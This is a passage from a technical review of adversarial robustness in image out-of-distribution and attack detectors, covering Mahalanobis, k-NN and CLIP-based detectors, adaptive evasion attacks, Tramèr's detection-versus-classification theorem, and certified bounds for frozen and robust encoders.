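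For example, suppose a network has two features and two classes with means (0, 0) and (10, 0), and $\Sigma=I$. An attack moves an image of the first class from (0, 0) to (6, 3). The boundary lies halfway between the means, so the image now gets the second label, and a softmax layer that matches these two distributions gives it a confidence of 99.995%. The logits look normal, but the features don't, because the image's Mahalanobis score is $4^2+3^2=25$, while a typical ID image scores about 2.

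Lee and colleagues set the weight of each layer in the full, multi-layer version of their detector by training a small logistic regression on clean and attacked images. The table gives the AUROC for telling the two apart, using a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method (BIM) is closely related to PGD, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a very small change to an image that produces the wrong label.

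| Attack used to set the layer weights | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same attack as in the test | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| FGSM only | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

These results are strong, but the formula needs different weights for detecting attacks and detecting OOD images, evidently because the same layers don't always reveal both. With CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the detector caught 91.9% of the OOD images at the usual 95% threshold when Lee and colleagues tuned it on OOD images, but 41.9% when they tuned it on FGSM images.

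A detector tuned on one attack can also fail badly on another. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, reran the detector on a ResNet-34 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset. When they tuned it for PGD, its AUROC against PGD was 91.5%. A version not tuned for each attack reached 13.1%, so it ranked most attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

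### Attackers who know about the detector

In all these tests, the attacker ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed how misleading such tests can be in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a year before Lee and colleagues published theirs. They attacked ten detectors from seven recent papers, each with up to three levels of attacker knowledge, from not knowing that a detector exists to knowing all its parameters.

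One of the ten detectors was a second network $D$ trained to separate clean images from attacked ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the adversarial images made by an attacker who did not know about it. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single function with one extra class. If the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z_F$, and the detector's output $Z_D$ is positive for images it considers adversarial, the merged logits are

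$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

Suppose the largest class logit is 5. If $Z_D=0.5$, the extra class has a logit of 7.5, so $G$ outputs that class and the input counts as detected. With $Z_D=-0.5$, the extra logit is only 2.5, and $G$ outputs one of the first $N$ classes instead. An ordinary attack that makes $G$ output a wrong label among those $N$ classes therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector at the same time. This attack succeeded every time. Adding the detector increased the average Euclidean size of the change to the input only from 2.05 to 2.31, and by less than 5% on CIFAR-10.

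Against attackers with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner also found that attacking with the most obvious loss function often made a detector look much more robust than it was, so an adaptive attack may fail only because the attacker chose the wrong loss.

The Mahalanobis score was not among the ten, but it has the same weakness. In the toy example, the attacker only has to continue from (6, 3) to (10, 0), where the score is zero and the label is still wrong. *Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (2019) tested an attack of this kind, which pulls an image's features towards those of a clean image from another class. It fooled what appears to be the Mahalanobis detector up to 80% of the time. The attack is harder without access to the detector's gradients, but it is still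 possible. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), an attacker with full access to the classifier but not to the detector modified adversarial images that a Mahalanobis detector had caught. After the attack, the detector missed 25.7% of them while the classifier still mislabelled them.

The most complete recent test, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), uses an unusual attack that makes large, visible changes to an image while keeping the classifier's original label. With the largest changes, the five people in a pilot study recognised only about 8% of the images, while a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 still gave the original label with near-total confidence. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean images, detectors based on softmax confidence or energy caught none of these images, while a Mahalanobis detector caught all of them.

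Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's objective, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{x'}\; L\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,d_{\text{Maha}}(x')\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_2\ge\epsilon_l$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss for the original label $y$, and $\epsilon_l$ is a minimum size for the change.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Classifier keeps the label | Caught by the attacked detector | Caught by a detector fitted on separate data |
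|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |

The last column matters most for detectors on public encoders. There, the attacker evaded the detector without using its means and covariance, only those of another detector fitted to different data on the same network, so keeping the fitted values secret gave no protection. The same evasion worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

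The changes in this test were still much larger than those in ordinary adversarial examples. Their Euclidean size was about 12, roughly seven times the largest that a budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR image, which probably made evasion easier. The detector caught 98% of ordinary PGD images when the attacker did not try to evade it, but Borji does not report the joint attack at that small budget. The initial 100% detection rate also depends on the network. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 43–50% of the large-change images before any attempt at evasion.

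### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting an attack is at most a little easier than classifying the attacked image correctly, if computing time does not matter. The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system that either labels the input or rejects it. The system is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The definition requires a correct label for the clean image because otherwise a system that rejects everything would count as robust.

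From any such system, one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, it works as follows:

1. Run the system on $\hat x$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return the label of that image.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search in step 2 must be able to find something, because the clean image $x$ is within range and the system accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

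$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon$$

so $x'$ is still within the distance at which the system never gives a wrong label. Whatever it finds has the right one. Error-correcting codes work in the same way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

For a deep network, searching every image in that range, as step 2 requires, is an intractable optimisation problem, so the resulting classifier exists but is too slow to use in practice. The theorem therefore can't refute a detector outright, and Tramèr uses it as a plausibility check instead. The construction needs no extra training data, and evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited by a shortage of data rather than of computation. If a detector's reported results imply a slow classifier far better than any known one, the more likely explanation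 is that its authors did not attack it hard enough.

The Mahalanobis detector fails this check. From its published error rates, Tramèr calculates a robust accuracy of at least 81% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 20/255, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defence. That implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, when the best one available at the time reached 59%. Twelve of the 14 detection defences that Tramèr examined implied similar breakthroughs. For one of them, the claimed robustness covered perturbations larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could replace one clean digit with another.

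A converse theorem turns a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ into a slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees, which prevent their robustness from being overstated, fit this pattern closely. One certified detector reached 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255.

None of this limits the detection of natural OOD images. The definition covers only ID images and altered versions of them, so it excludes a photograph of a house number, which has no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes. A detector could flag every house number and still accept every altered CIFAR-10 image. It would be an excellent OOD detector on unaltered data, but its existence would not imply a robust classifier. A system could also satisfy the theorem's definition while accepting every house number.

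The theorem doesn't cover OOD images altered to pass as ID either, but there is little reason to expect that problem to be easier. A detector that has to accept altered ID images and flag altered OOD images can't reject the difficult cases, because rejecting an ID image is an error. It is already a two-class classifier that has to be robust at the full distance $\varepsilon$.

### Does the prediction survive a small change?

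Some detectors change the image a little and watch what happens. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) apply six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is

$$C=\tfrac12 S+\tfrac12(1-D)$$

where $S$ is the share of the six changes that leave the label as it was and $D$ is the average change in the top confidence. A low $C$ suggests an attack, because blur or compression can partly undo a finely tuned perturbation but barely affects most clean images. They also measured feature drift, which is how far the encoder's features move under the same six changes.

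The table gives average AUROC for 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker used PGD to change the label and ignored the detectors.

| Score | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | House numbers (OOD) | CIFAR-100 (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 88.9% | 80.1% |
| Consistency | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
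| Feature drift | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 76.8% | 81.1% |

Of the four scores, feature drift is the best against PGD and the worst on house numbers, while softmax confidence is the reverse. This weakens the case for using one score for both tasks. The Mahalanobis score comes closest to doing well on both, and it improves as the perturbation budget grows, presumably because larger changes push the features further out.

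Kalita and Singh also attacked the consistency score on four of the networks. Their attack maximised the classification loss minus a weight $\lambda$ times the instability of the new prediction under the six changes.

| Budget | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 81% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 9% |
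| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 67% |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 5% |

The AUROC of 9% is less serious than it looks, because at that weight 94% of the attacks failed to change the label. Most of the attacked images probably became more stable versions of correctly classified pictures, which do no harm. The rows with a weight of 1 are more worrying. At 8/255, the attacker still succeeded 86% of the time, and the detector was closer to guessing than to reliable detection.

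The trade-off between fooling the classifier and staying stable may be real, or it may come from a weak attack. Kalita and Singh tried one objective with three weights and 20 steps, and they do not claim robustness. An attacker could search for the best weight for each image, or fool the classifier first and then improve stability. They also did not run an adaptive attack against feature drift or the Mahalanobis score, so the best results in the first table are untested against such attacks.

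### Guards with their own encoder

The detectors so far use the features or outputs of the classifier they protect. A detector with its own encoder needs only the image, so it can work with any classifier, including one whose internals are secret. This makes it plug-and-play across classifiers, without requiring it to work on any encoder other than its own.

Krakover and colleagues built such a guard, A4D, on CLIP. They wrote ten text prompts, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels", and measured an image's similarity to each. From 200 clean images, they computed the mean and spread of the ten similarities and the direction in which they vary most. A new image's score is its position along that direction. A4D needs no access to the classifier and takes about 9 milliseconds per image on one graphics card.

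The detector was tested alongside four classifiers on Tiny-ImageNet, against PGD and Square, an attack that uses only queries. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives AUROC.

| Classifier | PGD | Square | CW | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.7% | 93.6% | 78.0% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 98.0% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 98.2% | 97.8% | 77.3% | 78.6% |
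| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4% | 98.2% | 62.8% | 63.5% |

A4D transfers well between classifiers for PGD and Square attacks, but its performance varies much more for CW and DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues suggest that CLIP is sensitive to noise, and that CW and DeepFool's changes look less like noise because they follow the edges in the picture. If so, A4D is largely a noise detector and might also flag ordinary grainy photographs. It also needs more manual work than "zero-shot" suggests, because Krakover and colleagues chose the prompts by hand according to how well each one worked on validation images. A similar prompt, "A noisy image", was useless.

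All of these attacks target the classifier alone. Krakover and colleagues report no joint attack on the classifier and CLIP, though it is easy to write down:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)-\lambda\,s_{\text{CLIP}}(x+\delta)$$

The CLIP weights and the ten prompts are public, and an attacker could estimate the remaining numbers from a few hundred clean images. The attacker would have to fool two different networks within one budget, which should make the attack somewhat harder. But CLIP is a poor choice for the network that has to resist the attack, since Fort reversed a CLIP-based OOD score with changes of 1/255. Until someone tests an attack on both networks together, A4D's results apply only to attackers who don't know it is there.

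*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also compares images with text, but uses 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, food and other everyday things. It reduces the 70 similarities to a "response profile" of 43 numbers. These include the average similarity for each category, how much the similarities vary across related prompts, how far they are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network trained on clean and attacked images turns the profile into a score.

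In principle this detector could protect any classifier too, but the experiments only test it on attacks against the frozen CLIP-style model that supplies its similarities. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used three such models and trained a new detector for each, so their results are evidence that the detector can be refitted to related encoders. When trained only on PGD images, the detector had an AUROC of 90.1% to 99.8% on four other kinds of attack across three datasets. But on Tiny-ImageNet with the ViT-B/16 model, maximum softmax probability, a much simpler score, matched or beat it on four of five attacks, even when the detector was trained on the attack being tested.

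The response-profile detector was also tested against attacks that take the detector into account, which Krakover and colleagues did not try. Its AUROC, averaged over PGD, CW and an attack that bends the image slightly, was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. Mahalanobis detectors on the same encoder scored 69.3% and 73.2%. When the attacks were not optimised to evade the detector, the response-profile detector scored above 98% on both datasets with a ViT-B/16 encoder.

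An AUROC near 80% would be a good result if the attacks were strong, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report the attacker's objective or the share of attacks that still changed the label. Kalita and Singh's results show how much those details matter, because changing a single weight lowered their detector's AUROC from 81% to 9% and the attacker's success rate from 98% to 6%.

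## Can a detector be more robust than the encoder beneath it?

On ordinary encoders, the detector heads described so far lost much of their accuracy when the attacker targeted their scores. A better head can sometimes prevent this by ignoring features that an attacker moves easily, and in that sense a detector can be more robust than its encoder. But if an attacker can give an ID image and an OOD image exactly the same features, no head that receives only those features can tell the two apart.

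### When two images can reach the same features

Let $R(x)$ be the set of all feature vectors that an attacker can produce from $x$ within the budget:

$$R(x)=\{\phi(x+\delta):\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon\}$$

Suppose $x$ is ID, $x'$ is OOD, and $R(x)$ and $R(x')$ share a vector $z$. The attacker can then alter either image so that its features are $z$. A deterministic head gives $z$ a single score, so the detector treats both altered images alike. If it rejects them, it raises a false alarm on $x$, and if it accepts them, it misses $x'$.

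Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, prove this for two-class classifiers on a fixed encoder. They don't discuss OOD detection, but "accept" and "reject" are two classes, so the argument carries over. Their proof also covers heads that answer at random. If the head accepts $z$ with probability $p$, it is right about the altered $x$ with probability $p$ and about the altered $x'$ with probability $1-p$. These probabilities add up to 1, so a random head can't be right more than half the time on both.

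The same reasoning limits AUROC. Suppose that a share $c$ of all ID–OOD pairs overlap in this way and the attacker may alter both kinds of image. In each of these pairs, the attacker can raise the ID score at least to the score of $z$ and lower the OOD score at least that far, so the pair ends up tied or reversed. AUROC counts a tie as half, which gives

$$\text{robust AUROC}\le 1-\frac{c}{2}$$

If an attacker can alter both images in every ID–OOD pair so that their features match, no deterministic head can exceed 50% accuracy. The attack is harder when only OOD images can be altered, because the OOD image must then match the features of the unaltered ID image. Adaloglou and colleagues came close to this with a feature-matching attack on CLIP.

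An encoder creates overlaps by discarding information. Bhagoji and colleagues give an example with a ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs (1, 4) and (9, −5) are about 12.04 apart. Without the layer, an attacker needs a Euclidean budget of 6.02 to make them identical by moving both to the midpoint. With the layer, a budget of 5 is enough, because the attacker can move (1, 4) to (4, 0) and (9, −5) to (4, −5), and the layer turns both into (4, 0).

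Bhagoji and colleagues also searched for such collisions in small networks trained on two-class versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Layers that zeroed negative values or reduced the number of dimensions made collisions easier, as did making the networks narrower. Adversarial training made collisions harder. A PGD-style search found far fewer collisions than their specialised method, so a failed PGD search is weak evidence that two images can't collide. Their method does not handle networks with attention, so it can't compute $c$ for transformers such as DINOv2.

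### Features can move a long way without colliding

A detector can be robust even when its encoder is not, if the encoder's robustness is judged by how far its features move. Suppose an encoder maps an input $(x_1,x_2)$ to the features $(x_1,\,1000\,x_2)$. Changing the input by 0.1 can move the second feature by 100, but it moves the first by at most 0.1. If the first feature separates ID from OOD inputs, a detector whose head reads only that feature is robust.

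*Robust Feature Inference* (2023) applies this idea to trained classifiers by estimating how robust each feature direction is and keeping only the most robust ones. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves error bounds for a nearest-neighbour classifier that may abstain, even when the attacker can move features arbitrarily far within a random low-dimensional subspace. An OOD detector can't rely on these bounds directly, because a real attacker chooses the direction of movement and abstaining on an altered ID image is a false alarm.

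### How far can a nearest-neighbour score move?

To guarantee that a detector survives an attack, one has to limit how far its score can move. Let $D(x)$ be the largest distance that an attacker can move the features of $x$:

$$D(x)=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_2$$

The k-NN score has a simple limit, which follows from the triangle inequality and is not taken from a paper. If an image's score is $s$, then $k$ stored vectors lie within a distance $s$ of its features. After the attacker moves the features by $D$, those same $k$ vectors lie within $s+D$, so the new score is at most $s+D$. Running the argument backwards shows that it is at least $s-D$. An OOD image $x'$ is therefore certain to keep a higher score than an ID image $x$ if

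$$S(x')-S(x)>D(x)+D(x')$$

The gap between the clean scores must exceed the sum of the two displacements. For the detector of Sun and colleagues, which scales features to length 1, $D$ is measured after scaling. The table shows two invented encoders with the same clean scores.

| Encoder | Clean ID score | Clean OOD score | $D(x)$ | $D(x')$ | Highest possible ID score | Lowest possible OOD score |
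|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Unstable | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The ranking holds under any attack with the stable encoder, but it may reverse with the unstable one. The condition doesn't guarantee a reversal, because the features might move in a direction that barely changes their distance to the stored vectors.

Some detectors sum the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours instead of using only the $k$-th. Each distance can change by up to $D$, so the sum can change by up to $kD$, which is 0.75 for $k=5$ and $D=0.15$. The gaps between summed scores also grow roughly $k$-fold, so the detector is no weaker, but the gaps should be compared with $kD$ rather than $D$.

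*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) uses a similar argument for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image. It works directly on pixels, so no encoder can amplify the attack. But guaranteeing 99% robust accuracy requires $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ training images, where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\delta/2$ is the attack budget. For CIFAR images and $\delta=1/2$, that is $37\times 2^{3072}$. Good features make nearest neighbours useful with far fewer images, but robustness then depends on the displacement $D$.

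### Why Mahalanobis scores can move further

The Mahalanobis score does not treat all feature movements alike. Its square root is an ordinary distance after multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, so if the attacker moves the features by $\Delta$, the square root changes by at most

$$\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\rVert_2\le\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in any direction, as measured by $\Sigma$. Suppose that one feature has a variance of 100 and another has a variance of 0.01. Moving the high-variance feature by 1 changes the square-root score by at most 0.1, but moving the low-variance feature by 1 can change it by 10. Low-variance directions help on clean data because ID images rarely stray along them, but they also give an attacker a lot of leverage.

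This may partly explain why the relative Mahalanobis score was more robust to Fort's attacks. In a direction where the classes share a mean, the class Gaussians and the single Gaussian for all ID data have about the same variance. The score's two terms therefore cancel, and moving the features in that direction doesn't help the attacker.

Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, derive a guarantee for a classifier that picks the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, adjusted for each class's size and spread. If all classes are equally common and share one covariance, the label can't change while the features stay within

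$$r=\frac{m}{2\max_c\lVert\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu_{y})\rVert_2}$$

of their starting point. Here $m$ is the gap between the two smallest squared distances and $y$ is the predicted class. The inverse covariance appears in the denominator, so directions with little variance can shrink the safe radius. To convert $r$ into a radius for images, they use the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the features can move per unit of change in the image.

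On CIFAR-10 they report a clean accuracy of 90.1% and certified accuracies of 84.5% and 40.5% for Euclidean changes of 0.25 and 1.0. (A per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74.) They used a robust version of CLIP that they fine-tuned further to make its features more Gaussian, so the encoder was not off-the-shelf. They also estimated the Lipschitz constant by sampling, and if the estimate is too low, the certified robustness is overstated. The theorem guarantees that the label doesn't change, but an OOD detector needs the distance to stay stable.

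### Stable features can be useless

An encoder that maps every image to the same point has perfectly stable features, with $D(x)=0$ for any budget, but every image gets the same score, so AUROC is 50% with or without an attack. Rescaling causes a milder version of this problem, since dividing all features by 1,000 makes both the displacements and the gaps between unnormalised k-NN scores 1,000 times smaller.

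Definitions of robust features therefore need a requirement besides stability. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) requires each feature to have unit variance across the data, which rules out the constant encoder. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) measure how much information the features carry about the input and how much of it an attack can remove. Rescaling the features changes neither quantity. For a k-NN detector, the useful comparison is between the displacement and the score gap.

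Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, show how little stability can be worth on its own. They built a network whose output can't change by more than the Euclidean size of the change to the image, and trained it to estimate how far an image lies inside or outside the normal data. Their score is higher for normal images. With the sign reversed to match the convention used here, their guarantee for an attack of Euclidean size $\varepsilon$ on both kinds of image amounts to

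$$\text{robust AUROC}\ge\Pr\big[S(x')-S(x)>2\varepsilon\big]$$

This is the score-gap condition with both displacements replaced by $\varepsilon$. Unlike most guarantees in this area, it covers an anomaly score, not just a label, and it holds against every attack within the budget.

| Normal data | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed at 8/255 | Guaranteed at 36/255 | Guaranteed at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
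| One MNIST digit | 95.5% | 93.2% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| One CIFAR-10 class | 57.4% | 53.1% | 38.4% | 22.5% |

The budgets in the table are Euclidean. On a CIFAR image, a per-pixel budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change 55 times larger than the table's 8/255. The CIFAR-10 detector performs close to chance even on clean images, and when Béthune and colleagues trained on cats and tested on dogs, AUROC barely exceeded 55%. They point out that Euclidean distance between pixels poorly measures what a picture shows. A score that tracks that distance is stable but doesn't separate in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones.

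### What robustness does a frozen encoder pass on?

*A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) concludes that the feature-learning step determines whether a predictor is robust. Later theorems quantify this connection, mostly by dividing a margin by a bound on how fast the network's outputs can change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews this general approach.

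Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, study a frozen encoder with one linear layer on top. If $W_i$ is the layer's weight vector for class $i$ and $y$ is the predicted class, the label can't change as long as

$$D(x)\le\min_{j\ne y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from the image to the nearest decision boundary. Another of their theorems bounds how much an attack can raise the average loss. Apart from a sampling-error term, the bound is the average displacement multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the weights and the steepness of the loss.

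Neither theorem covers OOD scores, and a stable label does not imply a stable score. The reasoning does extend to the energy score, though. Logit $i$ changes by at most $\lVert W_i\rVert_2\,D(x)$, and the energy score never changes by more than the largest change in any logit, so

$$\big|S_{\text{energy}}(x+\delta)-S_{\text{energy}}(x)\big|\le\max_i\lVert W_i\rVert_2\;D(x)$$

Nern and colleagues tested their theorems on two robust encoders, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-100. They froze each encoder and trained a linear layer for a new dataset. The displacements in the table are averages of $D(x)$ and are comparable only within one encoder.

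| Encoder trained on | New dataset | Displacement | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Intel Image (landscapes and buildings) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% |

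The ImageNet encoder's displacement was 1.27 on ImageNet. It rose about 12-fold on CIFAR-10 and 42-fold on Fashion-MNIST, and robustness collapsed while clean accuracy stayed high. This is a problem for OOD detection because adversarial training keeps features stable on images like the training images, and OOD images can be very different. In the score-gap condition, $D(x')$ may therefore be far larger than measurements on the encoder's own training data suggest. Running an attack that pushes the features as far as possible gives an estimate of the displacement on new images without needing labels.

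The theorem is also conservative. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, only 13.4% of CIFAR-10 images satisfied the condition for a guaranteed label, but 42.2% were correctly classified under attack. The k-NN condition probably has the same weakness, since it assumes the features move in the worst possible direction.

Freezing the encoder was not always the best choice, because a frozen encoder can only pass on stability that it already has on the new data. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights for CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 42.2% to 3.9% with the CIFAR-100 encoder but rose from 15.8% to 38.4% with the ImageNet encoder.

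Zhu and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any head at all, linear or not. If $I$ is the information that the features still carry about the input after the worst attack, and all $K$ labels are equally common, the error rate under attack is at least

$$1-\frac{I+\log 2}{\log K}$$

With ten classes and $I=0.5$, every head errs on at least 48% of images. But OOD detection has only two labels, and with $K=2$ the lower bound becomes $-I/\log 2$, which is never above zero. The theorem therefore holds for OOD detectors but puts no useful limit on their error. Zhu and colleagues have a more informative result for two labels, but it assumes Gaussian data and an encoder that outputs a single bit.

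A more promising result for distance-based detectors comes from Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*. They average a frozen encoder's normalised features over many copies of the image with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For an attack of Euclidean size $\varepsilon$, the cosine similarity between the averaged features of the attacked image and the original features of the clean image is at least

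$$2\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)-1$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\hat S$, between 0 and 1, measures how stable the encoder's features are under random noise. Xia and colleagues apply the theorem to classification and retrieval, not OOD scores. But two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $\gamma$ are $\sqrt{2-2\gamma}$ apart, so the theorem also limits how much a k-NN score can change.

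The limit is currently loose. Xia and colleagues report the radius within which the similarity stays above 0.5. That threshold still allows a displacement of 1, half the largest possible distance between two such vectors. Keeping the displacement below 0.15, as in the stable example above, would require a similarity above 0.989. Even at the 0.5 threshold, the average radius on CLIP was only 0.118 with $\sigma=0.25$. By comparison, changing every colour value of a 224 × 224 image by 1/255 is a Euclidean change of about 1.5.

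Theory also gives some reason to expect robustness to carry over to new tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn a new classification task from examples in their input. After adversarial pretraining, these models can handle unseen tasks robustly without further adversarial training, whereas after standard pretraining they can't reach the best possible robustness even with unlimited tasks and examples. But the new tasks come from the same mathematical family as the old ones, so the result doesn't cover the kind of shift that made the ImageNet encoder fail on Fashion-MNIST.

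### The same head on an ordinary and a robust encoder

The clearest experimental test is in *Killing It with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a novelty detector called ZARND. The detector stores the features of normal images and scores a new image by the sum of its distances to the $k$ nearest ones. Its encoder is a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Mirzaei and colleagues applied the same scoring rule to an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the encoder's training.

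The attack used 100 steps of PGD on the k-NN score itself, raising it for normal images and lowering it for anomalous ones. The table gives AUROC. For datasets with several classes, such as CIFAR-10, this is the average over runs that treat each class in turn as normal.

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, PGD | Robust, clean | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 62.4% |
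| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 93.6% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 62.9% |
| MNIST | 4/255 | 96.0% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 97.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4/255 | 94.7% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 89.5% |
| Head CT scans | 2/255 | 90.9% | 0.0% | 89.0% | 80.1% |
| Brain MRI scans | 2/255 | 82.3% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 69.6% |
| Covid-19 images | 2/255 | 92.2% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 56.7% |
| MVTec-AD (industrial defects) | 2/255 | 74.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 30.1% |

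On CIFAR-10, the robust encoder lowers clean AUROC by 4 points and raises AUROC under attack by 62 points. Changing the detector head matters much less there. When Mirzaei and colleagues replaced k-NN with a Gaussian mixture model, AUROC under PGD was still 0.0% on the ordinary encoder and 62.7% on the robust one. The choice of detector head mattered more on other data, such as the head scans, where the Gaussian mixture reached only 66.7% on the robust encoder.

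An AUROC of 0.0% shows that the attacker can reverse the scores of two particular heads on the ordinary encoder. A head that gave every image the same score would have done better, at 50%. The result doesn't prove that the encoder's reachable sets overlap, because some other head might still use features that separate the attacked images. The experiment is strong evidence that standard heads need a robust encoder, but weaker evidence that every possible head does.

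*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a different task, detecting adversarial examples aimed at a classifier. Adversarially training the classifier, a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, improved detection without any change to the detector.

Even with a robust encoder, AUROC on MVTec-AD fell to 30.1% under a budget of only 2/255. Low clean AUROC can't fully explain this, because the Covid-19 images had almost the same clean AUROC, 72.1%, and kept 56.7% under the same budget. Clean AUROC doesn't measure how large the score gaps are or how far an attack can move the features.

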